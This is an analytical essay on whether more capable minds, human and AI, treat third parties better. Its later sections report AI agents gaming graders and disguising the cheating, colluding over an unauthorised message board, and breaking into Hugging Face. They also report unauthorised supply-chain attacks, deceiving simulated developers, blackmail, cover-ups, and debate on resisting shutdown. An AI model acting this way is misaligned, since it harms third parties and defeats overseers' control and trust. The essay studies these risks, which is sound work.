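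Ethicists differed from professors outside philosophy much more in their opinions about eating meat than in what they ate. About 60% of the ethicists said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference too small to rule out chance.

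This doesn't disprove internalism, because the ethicists may have felt some motivation to avoid meat and a stronger desire to eat it. But it counts against the hope that moral knowledge will reliably control behaviour. The study is weaker evidence about intelligence, because professors in every department are probably well above average. It compares people who have thought a lot about ethics with similarly able people who have thought about something else.

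An experiment with students gives more support to Singer, who was one of the researchers. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, randomly assigned over 1,000 students to discuss the ethics of either eating factory-farmed meat or giving to charity. The share of campus meal purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who discussed meat, and did not fall among the others. The students could also watch a video about factory farming, so disgust may have had as much effect as argument. Giving up about one meat meal in seven is also a much smaller sacrifice than DuPont would have made by stopping PFOA production.

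### The Nuremberg defendants

In 1945, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave a German version of a standard intelligence test to 21 leading Nazis awaiting trial at Nuremberg. He published their scores in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). The average was 128, a higher score than about 97% of people get.

| Defendant | IQ | Outcome of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Hjalmar Schacht, economics minister | 143 | Acquitted |
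| Arthur Seyss-Inquart, ruler of the occupied Netherlands | 141 | Death sentence |
| Hermann Göring, head of the air force | 138 | Death sentence |
| Albert Speer, armaments minister | 128 | 20 years in prison |
| Julius Streicher, newspaper publisher | 106 | Death sentence |

Göring's and Seyss-Inquart's exact IQ scores are doubtful, partly because the test adjusted for age in a way that favoured older men. But both men were clearly intelligent, and both helped run a government that murdered millions of people. These two cases are enough to refute the idea that high intelligence guarantees good values.

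The defendants' test scores don't show that intelligent people are more likely to commit atrocities. Reaching the top of any government takes ability, so the leaders who defeated the Nazis might have scored just as highly. To find out whether intelligence made Germans more or less likely to support the regime, researchers would need test scores for people who resisted it and people who stayed out of politics. The defendants' ability did, however, help them into positions where their orders could kill millions.

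### Does a tendency matter if there is no guarantee?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a brilliant mind could have terrible goals, but in *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023) he objects to treating this as the normal case. He calls the idea that intelligence and morality are unrelated in practice the "practical version" of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that anyone who believes it cannot also believe that education and knowledge make people morally better.

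Aaronson's main example is Nazi Germany. Dung restates the point in a summary of his own paper, writing that very few great scientists supported the Nazis and that most outstanding researchers left and spoke out against Hitler, while much of the population supported him. Aaronson adds that the academics who joined the Nazis were mostly second-rate.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. In April 1933, the Nazis began dismissing Jewish professors. Albert Einstein and many of the other scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish spouses, so they had urgent reasons to oppose the regime regardless of their intelligence. A fair comparison would use scientists whom the Nazis did not threaten. Some of them supported the regime enthusiastically, including Philipp Lenard, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics and appears on Armstrong's list.

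Aaronson's argument about education also has a gap, because education can improve people's conduct without improving their values. The landlord will replace her boiler if she learns that an explosion is twice as likely as she thought, because she already cares a little about her tenants. A landlord who didn't care about her tenants at all could learn the same fact and change only her insurance.

Still, Aaronson is right that a tendency can matter. Most people care a little about others, so better reasoning may often make them safer to live next to, whether or not it makes them kinder. How reassuring this is depends on how many people hold power and how much harm each could do. If ten people with an IQ of 145 each ran a dangerous factory, even the invented correlation of 0.5 would leave about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them was less generous than average.

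## Do more capable AI systems treat third parties better?

Philosophers can argue about which goals a very capable AI could have, but finding out how the systems that companies build behave requires experiments. Most of these experiments involve language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Language models answer questions, and when developers connect them to other software, they can also carry out long tasks as "agents" with little supervision.

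### How language models acquire their behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. This writing includes both kind letters and blackmail threats, and a good predictor has to be able to continue either. Developers then train the model further to make some kinds of response more likely, for example by having people rate its answers and rewarding the ones they prefer. Many recent models, called reasoning models, also practise on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

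Training doesn't always reward good conduct. If a program checks only whether a model's code passes a test, a model that cheats on the test gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

Newer models are usually more capable, but their developers have usually also put more work into their conduct. Suppose a company's old model misbehaves in 10% of tests. Extra capability alone would raise the rate to 15% in the next model, but better training lowers it to 5%. The more capable model then behaves better, even though the extra capability by itself made misbehavior more likely. To separate the effects of capability and training, researchers can compare similar models of different sizes or change one thing about a single model.

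The rule from the first section can describe an AI's choices whether or not the AI has feelings. Here b is how much an act helps with the AI's task, and w is how much other people's losses count in its choices.

### Moral dilemmas

Larger models' answers to moral dilemmas tend to be closer to people's. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models on cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that had collected 40 million human decisions. In each case, a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, which differ in ways such as size, age and whether they are crossing legally.

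The researchers measured how much each of nine factors changed a model's choices. A value of 0.6 for group size, for example, means that the car is 60 percentage points more likely to spare a group if it is the larger one. They then calculated the model's distance from people:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's value for a factor and h is the human value. A model that differs from people by 0.3 on four factors and matches them on the other five has a distance of √(4 × 0.09) = 0.6. The closest model in the study, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, also had a distance of 0.6.

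Among models whose size is public, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values set during training. Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while those with 1 billion and 3 billion had distances of 1.2 and 1.5.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model versions with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Distance from people's judgments was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10. A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer (10^−0.10 = 0.79), and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models.

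Takemoto found that release date explained nothing more once he had accounted for size, which suggests that better training methods weren't responsible. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so methods had little time to change, and he accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of size from the effects of whatever else changes with it. Ahmad and Takemoto found that models of the same size can differ widely. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both have versions with 8 billion parameters, but the distance was 0.8 for the first and 1.6 for the second. According to Takemoto's formula, a model would have to be a thousand times smaller for its distance to double.

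A model whose choices are closer to people's is also not necessarily better. People in the original experiment tended to spare fit people over overweight people, and high-status people over low-status people. GPT-4 slightly favoured overweight people, which moved its choices further from theirs. It also spared the larger group more consistently than people did, which many people would consider an improvement.

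These results, like people's answers to the trolley problem, provide little evidence about willingness to harm others for gain, because the models had nothing to gain from either answer.

### Cooperation games

In games played for points, a model can gain at other players' expense. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared an ordinary model and a reasoning model from each of four companies, and found that the reasoning models cooperated much less. Its public goods game works like the four-player example described earlier, except that each player either keeps 100 points or puts them all into the pot. Contributing leaves a player 50 points worse off and gives the other three 150 between them, so contributing makes sense if w is above one-third.

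| Company | Ordinary model: times it paid in, out of 100 | Reasoning model: times it paid in, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | The same model with extended thinking: 93 |

Claude's result shows that reasoning doesn't always make a model much less cooperative. But when it could share 100 points with a partner, even Claude's average gift fell from 41 points to 32 with extended thinking.

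The two models in most of the pairs may differ in more than reasoning, because the companies trained them separately. Li and Shirado avoided this problem by testing GPT-4o with and without instructions to reason in steps. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered at once, but only 33% of the time when it first wrote out 15 steps. The model's training was the same in both cases, so the reasoning must have changed its choices.

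It is less clear that the reasoning made GPT-4o more selfish. A model that has to break a problem into steps may treat the game as a mathematics exercise and try to get the most points. In one trial, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and protect its own interests. The points were also worthless, so taking them hurt nobody. A model that maximises its score here could still be careful with someone's savings.

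When the models played ten rounds together, groups of four GPT-4os earned over five times as much as groups of four o1s. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, but GPT-4o then cooperated less. Among people, however, the more intelligent groups became more cooperative in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The results may differ partly because Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, which made it harder to work out that cooperating would earn them more.

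In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a longer game of 15 rounds. In each round, every player had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a pot, which grew by 60% before the players shared it equally. Players could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other.

Llama 3.3, an ordinary model with 70 billion parameters, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about the same as people in an earlier experiment (18.3). The other ordinary models averaged between 13.7 and 14.9. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged only 5.4, and the other reasoning models averaged between 9.2 and 12.6. However, the researchers could afford to run the game only once with two of the reasoning models.

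Some of the results don't fit the title. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested the reasoning model o3-mini at three increasing levels of effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although the highest figure comes from a single run. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 of its 20 tokens in this game but contributed only 23% of the time in Li and Shirado's game. The same model can therefore look generous or selfish depending on the game's rules and wording.

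Ordinary models may also cooperate partly because they misunderstand how contributing affects their own earnings. In one round, Llama 3.3 wrote that contributing everything would increase the pot and therefore its own earnings. But when all seven players share a pot, each token a player contributes returns only 0.23 tokens to that player (1.6 ÷ 7). Llama 3.3 also gave influencing the other players as a reason, which could have made contributing worthwhile. As in experiments with people, a player who understands the rules better may contribute less without caring less about the others.

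The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so the studies' results may not hold for newer systems.

Reasoning seems to have opposite effects in the dilemmas and the games. Takemoto found that reasoning models were closer to people in the dilemmas, especially when the models were small. His figures imply that reasoning reduced the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters but only about 9% for one with 100 billion. These results are compatible with those from the games, because a model that reasons more may be better at working out both what people think is right and how to get more points. Ethics professors show a similar gap between judgment and behavior when they condemn eating meat but eat about as much of it as their colleagues.

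### Consistency and sudden changes

More capable models also seem to have more consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examines whether a model's choices between many pairs of outcomes fit a single ranking. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such ranking. The choices of more capable models came closer to fitting one.

A model can be consistent without being kind, like a landlord who always puts $1 of her own above $10 of her tenants' money. But consistency makes tests more useful, because a model's choices in one situation then better predict its choices in another. It also means that a model with a low w could put other people at risk in many situations.

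Small amounts of training can greatly change how a model behaves. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned models, or gave them extra training, on the narrow task of writing computer code with security flaws. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that this could also make a model give harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, on subjects such as power and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The models could still refuse directly harmful requests, so they had not simply lost their restraints.

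Researchers later produced the same effect in several families of models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. In some cases, it was enough to train a "rank-1 adapter", which adjusts a model using very few values. For a part of the model that contains a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, a rank-1 adapter needs only 10,000 values, whereas changing every number independently would take 25 million.

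A change this small is unlikely to make a model much more or less capable overall, though a full test would measure its abilities before and after. So two models with nearly the same capability can probably behave very differently, as the orthogonality thesis allows. However, most of this evidence comes from models' answers to questions, and a model that gives a cruel answer might not act cruelly.

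*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but stronger on some questions than on others. The researchers varied the training schedule but found no strong examples of a model learning the narrow task equally well with less damage to its other behaviour. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards, so the harmful tendencies may depend partly on what it had learned earlier.

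### Misconduct in successive models

OpenAI's own tests suggest that its newer models behave better. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated workplaces, OpenAI found that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and attributes this to changes throughout its training, from the choice of text to the way the company graded its behaviour.

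Another OpenAI test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model exceeds its authority to complete it. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the release, Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its usual safeguards, compared with 0.0% for Astra. This is a large improvement if OpenAI tested both models under the same conditions. But OpenAI designed the test after an incident in which its agents misbehaved in this way, and it is easier to train a model to avoid a known failure than an unforeseen one. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that its new model is safe.

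Outside testers have found less improvement. The Decoder reports that all five models cheated when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested their hacking skills. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The differences between these OpenAI models could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 runs from about 11% to 17%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

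Cheating on a test usually harms nobody outside it, so AISI also studied supply chain attacks, which harm third parties by damaging software they rely on. In an evaluation AISI published on 28 September 2026, Astra carried out these attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block this kind of activity, and it ran everything in a simulation, so no real systems were at risk.

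Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state clearly which parts of the simulation Astra was allowed to attack. Astra still occasionally attacked other targets, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of its behaviour. But it may have noticed signs that the targets weren't real. A model that recognises a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it expects testers to be watching.

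### Willingness, ability and opportunity

A more capable model can complete more attacks without being more willing to attack. The chance that a model causes harm is

opportunity × willingness × ability

Opportunity is the chance that the model is in a position to do the harm. Willingness is the chance that it then tries, and ability is the chance that it succeeds if it tries. All the models in AISI's simulation had the opportunity, so the difference in completed attacks must come from willingness, ability or both. The figures in the table are invented, but each row matches the reported rates to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

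| Possible explanation | Sol tries | Sol succeeds | Astra tries | Astra succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally willing, but Astra is abler | 40% | 16% | 40% | 73% |
| Astra is less willing, but much abler | 60% | 10.5% | 32% | 91% |
| Equally able, but Astra is more willing | 8% | 79% | 37% | 79% |

If Astra is more capable but less willing to attack, OpenAI could be right that it is better aligned, even though it completed over four times as many attacks. However, AISI found that Astra also carried out more unauthorised attack activity overall, including deceiving simulated developers. This is some evidence that Astra was more willing, although even the early stages of an attack take skill.

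Astra is certainly more capable than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI told models to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol always failed. The models were following instructions, so the test doesn't measure their willingness to do harm. AISI had again switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

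A successful run typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Cheaper attacks leave a larger net gain (b) for anyone who carries them out, including a person who misuses the model.

A new model can be more dangerous to potential victims than the old one even if its developer has improved its conduct, because large gains in ability can outweigh the improvement. If the new model is half as willing to attack but its chance of success rises from 16% to 73%, it will complete more than twice as many attacks.

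An AI system's opportunity to harm third parties depends mainly on people. During another AISI test of hacking skill, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 such actions by Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI says only two involved Sol, but that doesn't show Sol was less willing to take them, because the models may have done different numbers of runs.

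AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its instructions described the simulated networks to attack and listed some systems as off limits. Without internet access, the same models could not have reached anyone outside the test, however willing they were.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack that Amodei cited when he called for slower AI development grew out of attempts to cheat on a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit security flaws, and hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for their study of the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

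In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that one agent decided it could not solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, used the board to help each other cheat. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test.

The agents mistakenly thought that the automatic scoring system would fail them if their cheating was obvious, so they spent days trying to disguise it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common goal in their written reasoning was to find out how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it. Others were looking for answers to particular tasks, or for passwords and computers that the group could use.

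The agents therefore seem to have had no particular wish to harm Hugging Face. In the rule's terms, they stood to gain a pass (b), worried about getting caught (q), and seem to have given little weight to Hugging Face's losses (w). A penalty protects third parties only if it makes harming them less attractive, and the agents' worry about getting caught did the opposite by giving them a reason to attack. DuPont's fear of lawsuits similarly made things worse by leading the company to avoid studying PFOA.

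This account relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them. OpenAI says testers need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. It also limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so the investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

The incident provides little evidence about whether more capable models are more willing to do harm. Most of the agents involved ran an unreleased OpenAI model that the investigators call "highly persistent", while Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. These shares depend partly on how many agents ran each model.

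The agents were, however, very good at cooperating. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others, and some risked failing their own tasks. They would probably have done well in a public goods game, but such games measure how players treat each other, not how they treat third parties such as Hugging Face.

At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but this did not prevent the attack. One agent found login details for Hugging Face and later worked out how to misuse the company's systems, and within hours hundreds of others were using its method. When so many agents can share what they find, even a small chance that any one of them will start an attack is dangerous. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting one, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one agent would do so (1 − 0.999^1,200).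 If a developer halved the chance for each agent but ran ten times as many, the overall chance would rise to more than 99%.

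## Can evidence about people show how capable AI will act?

Tests of today's AI models are a limited guide to future models, which will be more capable and trained differently. Researchers have much more data on people, and might try to use it to predict how future systems will behave.

### The argument from people to AI

The best case for expecting capable AI to act well goes roughly like this:

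1. In some large records, more intelligent people help others more and harm them less. Swedish men with higher test scores give to charity more often and commit fewer violent crimes, and part of each link remains when researchers compare brothers.
2. AI systems learn from human writing. If they can pick up human reasoning from it, they can probably pick up human values too, along with whatever connects the two.
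3. So more capable systems should tend to treat people better.

This argument is only about a tendency, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't refute it. A brilliant mind that cares only about paperclips may be possible but still very unlikely to emerge from training on human books and letters. Larger models also answer moral dilemmas more like people do, as we would expect if the argument is right.

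The evidence for the first step is mixed. Intelligence has almost no correlation with broad measures of kindness, and intelligent people may commit fewer crimes because they have better ways to earn money. Everyday impressions are inconclusive. A parent may notice that children in a gifted class are nicer to each other than children in an ordinary one, but other people think of clever children as mean, and schools may favour well-behaved children when choosing pupils for gifted classes.

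The second step leaves out how much cruelty human writing contains. In tests, some of Anthropic's Claude models have resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, traces this to what the models learned from predicting text, which later training didn't fully remove. Even a model that perfectly copied one very intelligent writer might be selfish, since intelligence only weakly predicts generosity.

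### Would the same causes operate in AI?

If intelligence makes people safer to be around, this is evidence about AI only if the same causes operate in AI. The table lists the main possible causes, along with two ways intelligence could make people more dangerous. The last column gives judgements, because researchers have tested few of these causes directly in AI.

| Possible cause in people | Effect on third parties | Does it hold for AI? |
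|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing consequences | Safer | Yes, but it helps only if the system cares about the harm |
| Patience | Safer | Only if trained in |
| Gains from repeated dealings | Safer | Fails for people who can't respond |
| Schooling in shared norms | Safer | Only if trained in |
| Having more to lose | Safer | Mostly fails |
| Moral reflection | Safer | Only if trained in |
| Better rationalisation | Less safe | Probably holds |
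| Better concealment | Less safe | Holds |

A more capable system should estimate p, the probability of harm, more accurately. This protects other people only if w, the weight the system gives to their losses, is above zero. If w is zero, then w × p × H is zero however likely the harm is and however large H, the size of the harm, is.

Patience discourages crime because the gain usually comes at once and the punishment later. How patient an AI system is depends on its training. In one common method, developers choose how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one if each step reduces its value by 1%, and for almost nothing if each step reduces it by 10%.

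A patient system with bad aims could be especially dangerous. Anthropic considers whether a model might behave well for many months to avoid getting caught. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, because it would have expected to see some failures along the way.

People who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to cooperate. An AI agent may finish its task and never deal with the same customer again. Its developer could lose that customer, but the agent will care about this only if training has made it care. With both people and AI, repeated dealings don't protect third parties who can't respond.

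In the Minnesota study, more intelligent people became less traditional than others only if they went to college, perhaps because they absorbed more of what their teachers conveyed. Training is an AI system's equivalent of school, and a capable model may also learn its lessons more thoroughly, including bad ones. For example, the model that learns fastest may become the best at cheating if a badly designed exercise rewards it.

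A surgeon who robs a bank risks her career and freedom, but an AI system has no career, and nobody can send it to prison. Its developer can retrain it or shut it down, but that threat deters the system only if it takes the threat into account when choosing what to do. A system that does so also has a reason to hide its misconduct or resist being shut down.

Moral reflection may bring people's values closer together. Someone who questions a prejudice she learned from her neighbours may fall back on feelings that most people share, such as sympathy for a child in pain. An AI system would have something similar only if its training had produced it. Reflection has limits in people too, as the study of ethics professors showed.

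Rationalisation needs much the same skills as honest reasoning, so capable systems are probably good at it. GPT-6 Astra may have been rationalising when it treated a reply that was probably automatic as permission to attack.

Hiding an action depends on planning and on predicting what other people will notice, and both improve with capability. Anthropic saw that earlier versions of Mythos Preview, in rare cases, covered up what they had done. But developers can read an AI system's written reasoning, examine its internal activity and put it through the same situation thousands of times, which nobody can do with an executive.

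If these judgements are right, most of the causes that protect third parties depend on what developers train into a system, while the two that endanger them come with capability. More capable AI could still behave better than less capable AI, but only if training and oversight improve fast enough.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Humans are the most intelligent species and dominate the others, so some people expect a more intelligent AI to dominate humans. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks this confuses intelligence with the desire for power.

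LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Intelligence helped our ancestors gain status and have children, but they would not have sought status without instincts that evolution gave them. Other intelligent animals have different instincts. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have an instinct for survival or dominance.

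LeCun thinks that intelligence and the desire to dominate are unrelated even in people. Business Insider reports that he gave Albert Einstein as an example of a brilliant person who didn't seek power. According to The Decoder, he also observed that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. The Swedish data partly support him. Physicians had higher test scores than chief executives of large companies, although those executives still scored well above average. Intelligence may help people gain power without making them want it more.

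The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that an AI system could become dangerous without any desire for power. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their online exchange. Russell imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It gets 1 point for the coffee, but there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses a button that disables the person, so it presses the button.

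LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards. In this example, the designer could subtract points for disabling anyone, and any penalty above 0.01 points would be enough. LeCun compared a machine without such safeguards to a car without brakes. He also thinks AI will be much easier to control than people, because designers can change a machine's goals directly, while parents and governments have to rely on education and law.

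Richard Mallah, who also took part, objected that there are too many exceptions to write down. A designer who remembers to penalise disabling people might forget to penalise deceiving them. Russell gave the example of Facebook, which had once tried to maximise clicks. LeCun had pointed out that the company stopped, but Russell replied that it had still given the wrong goal to a system with billions of users.

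Zador argued that attacking people would be a bad plan for the robot because they might retaliate. This kind of deterrence depends on how likely a system is to be held to account (q) and how much it would lose if it were (L). It weakens as the system gets better at hiding or defending itself.

LeCun and Zador have a good argument against the idea that intelligence by itself creates a desire for power, but the attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can do harm without such a desire. The argument also undermines the hope that capable AI will be kind, because if intelligence provides only the means to achieve goals, it doesn't provide concern for people either.

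LeCun therefore has to rely on people to choose good goals and stay in charge. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he predicts that AI systems will work like research assistants and that "we will still be their boss" even if they are better than us at solving problems.

### Beyond the human range

Even a reliable link between intelligence and good conduct in people would be weak evidence of how systems far more capable than any person would act. If intelligence and generosity have a correlation of 0.1, expected generosity rises by a tenth of a standard deviation for every 15 IQ points. An agent would need an IQ of 550 for its expected generosity to be 3 standard deviations above average. That score is meaningless, because IQ is measured relative to other people, and no population could be large enough to contain someone that far above average.

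A link can also reverse outside the range in which researchers observed it. Suppose people with more ability have better jobs to lose but are harder to catch. With invented figures, fear of punishment might work like this:

| Agent | Chance of being caught (q) | Loss if caught (L) | Expected penalty (q × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able person | 40% | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Abler person | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 |
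| AI system that nobody can catch | 0% | Any amount | $0 |

A researcher who studied only people would conclude that the more capable an agent is, the more punishment deters it, which would be true of those people but not of the AI system.

Critics of using evidence about people to predict how AI will act make a similar point about rockets. Large rockets blow up less often than small ones, presumably because their builders spend more on testing them. That pattern is no reason to trust an untested rocket a hundred times larger than any before it.

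More intelligent people commit fewer crimes, and a defender of the argument can fairly ask why, since nobody tests human brains before people enter society. Better jobs, having more to lose and a shared upbringing could explain much of the difference. AI systems have no jobs to lose, and their developers control the training that takes the place of an upbringing.

### Less willing but more dangerous

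An AI system can become less willing to impose risk and still do more harm, because the damage it can do may grow faster than its willingness falls. Suppose an old system takes a harmful shortcut in 2% of tasks, and each shortcut does $1,000 of damage to third parties. If a new system takes such shortcuts half as often but can do a hundred times as much damage with each one, its average damage per task could be 50 times as high.

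| System | Willingness | Reach | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | $1,000 | $20 |
| New | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |

Expected harm grows fiftyfold (0.5 × 100). It would return to $20 only if the new system took harmful shortcuts in 0.02% of tasks, or 1 in 5,000.

Among full brothers in Sweden, a man who scored one standard deviation higher on an intelligence test was about a third less likely to be convicted of a violent crime. The human data therefore suggest that a modest rise in ability would reduce the chance of harmful conduct by less than half. A link this weak cannot offset a large increase in the number of people an agent can affect.

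In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, meaning that its aims and conduct came closest to what Anthropic intended. But Anthropic also thought the model probably posed a greater risk from misalignment than any it had released before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes an analogy from the model's *System Card* (2026), in which a careful, experienced mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner. The experienced guide can take them on harder climbs, where a single mistake may kill them.

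In its risk report, Anthropic separately estimated how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt something harmful and how likely such an attempt was to succeed. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic was judging its own product, although it had little commercial reason to say the risk had gone up.

### Why people trust capable machines

Many people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments with 3,895 participants, mostly British. Myers and Everett registered all nine in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

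In one experiment, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. The description said experts had found that the man or AI was either extremely intelligent or had very low intelligence. Participants rated the intelligent versions as more moral, and described intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

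In another experiment, 739 people first read about an unintelligent Tom or OmegaAI. They then read that a pill had made Tom superhumanly intelligent, or that a machine learning breakthrough had done the same for OmegaAI. The reported coefficients imply that Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

Participants might have meant only that an intelligent machine would understand moral rules better. To check this, Myers and Everett defined intelligence in later experiments as the ability to achieve any goal. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing what people consider wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm. Both ratings rose with intelligence, though competence rose more.

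Each effect size in the table is the average change divided by how much the change varied between participants. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Rating after a rise in intelligence | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation, rated before and after (362 people) | 1.07 | 0.56 |
| Trustworthiness, rated before and after (362 people) | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| Expected change in moral motivation, asked directly (365 people) | 0.92 | 0.89 |

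People consistently expected intelligence to improve moral motivation, but they expected a bigger improvement in AI only in some of the experiments. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked directly how much each trait would change. Participants who rated the same character twice may have guessed that the researchers expected a change, but this can't explain the whole result, because people who read only one description made the same inference.

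When the researchers asked directly, participants expected the rise in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These answers make sense if participants thought it would have better intentions but also be more capable. In other experiments, higher intelligence made AI seem slightly less dangerous or had no clear effect on how dangerous it seemed.

Myers and Everett argue that people who trust capable AI may be roughly right about current systems, but for the wrong reason. In their view, today's more capable models are better aligned mainly because companies have worked hard to align them. Someone who credits intelligence instead will wrongly trust a capable model whose developer skipped that work. If voters and politicians make this mistake, they may see less need to require the safety work that makes current models behave well.

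The explanation is plausible, but the studies of moral dilemmas that Myers and Everett cite don't establish it. In Takemoto's study, newer models' answers were no closer to people's than those of older models of the same size, although release date is a crude measure of safety training. A better test would compare equally capable models with and without that training. The experiments also used short descriptions of imaginary machines, so people who have worked with a real AI agent might answer differently.

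### What would justify trust?

To trust a particular AI system, people need evidence of how it acts when harming others would help it with its task. Good answers about ethics show only that the system can say what people want to hear. A test of its conduct should seem real to the system and let it succeed by doing harm.

Testers need more runs when each failure could do more harm. If a system never misbehaves in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehavior is below about 3 ÷ n. They therefore need about 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 15,000 to show that it is below 0.02%, the rate that would keep expected harm at its old level in the earlier example. Even then, the result applies only to situations like the ones they tested.

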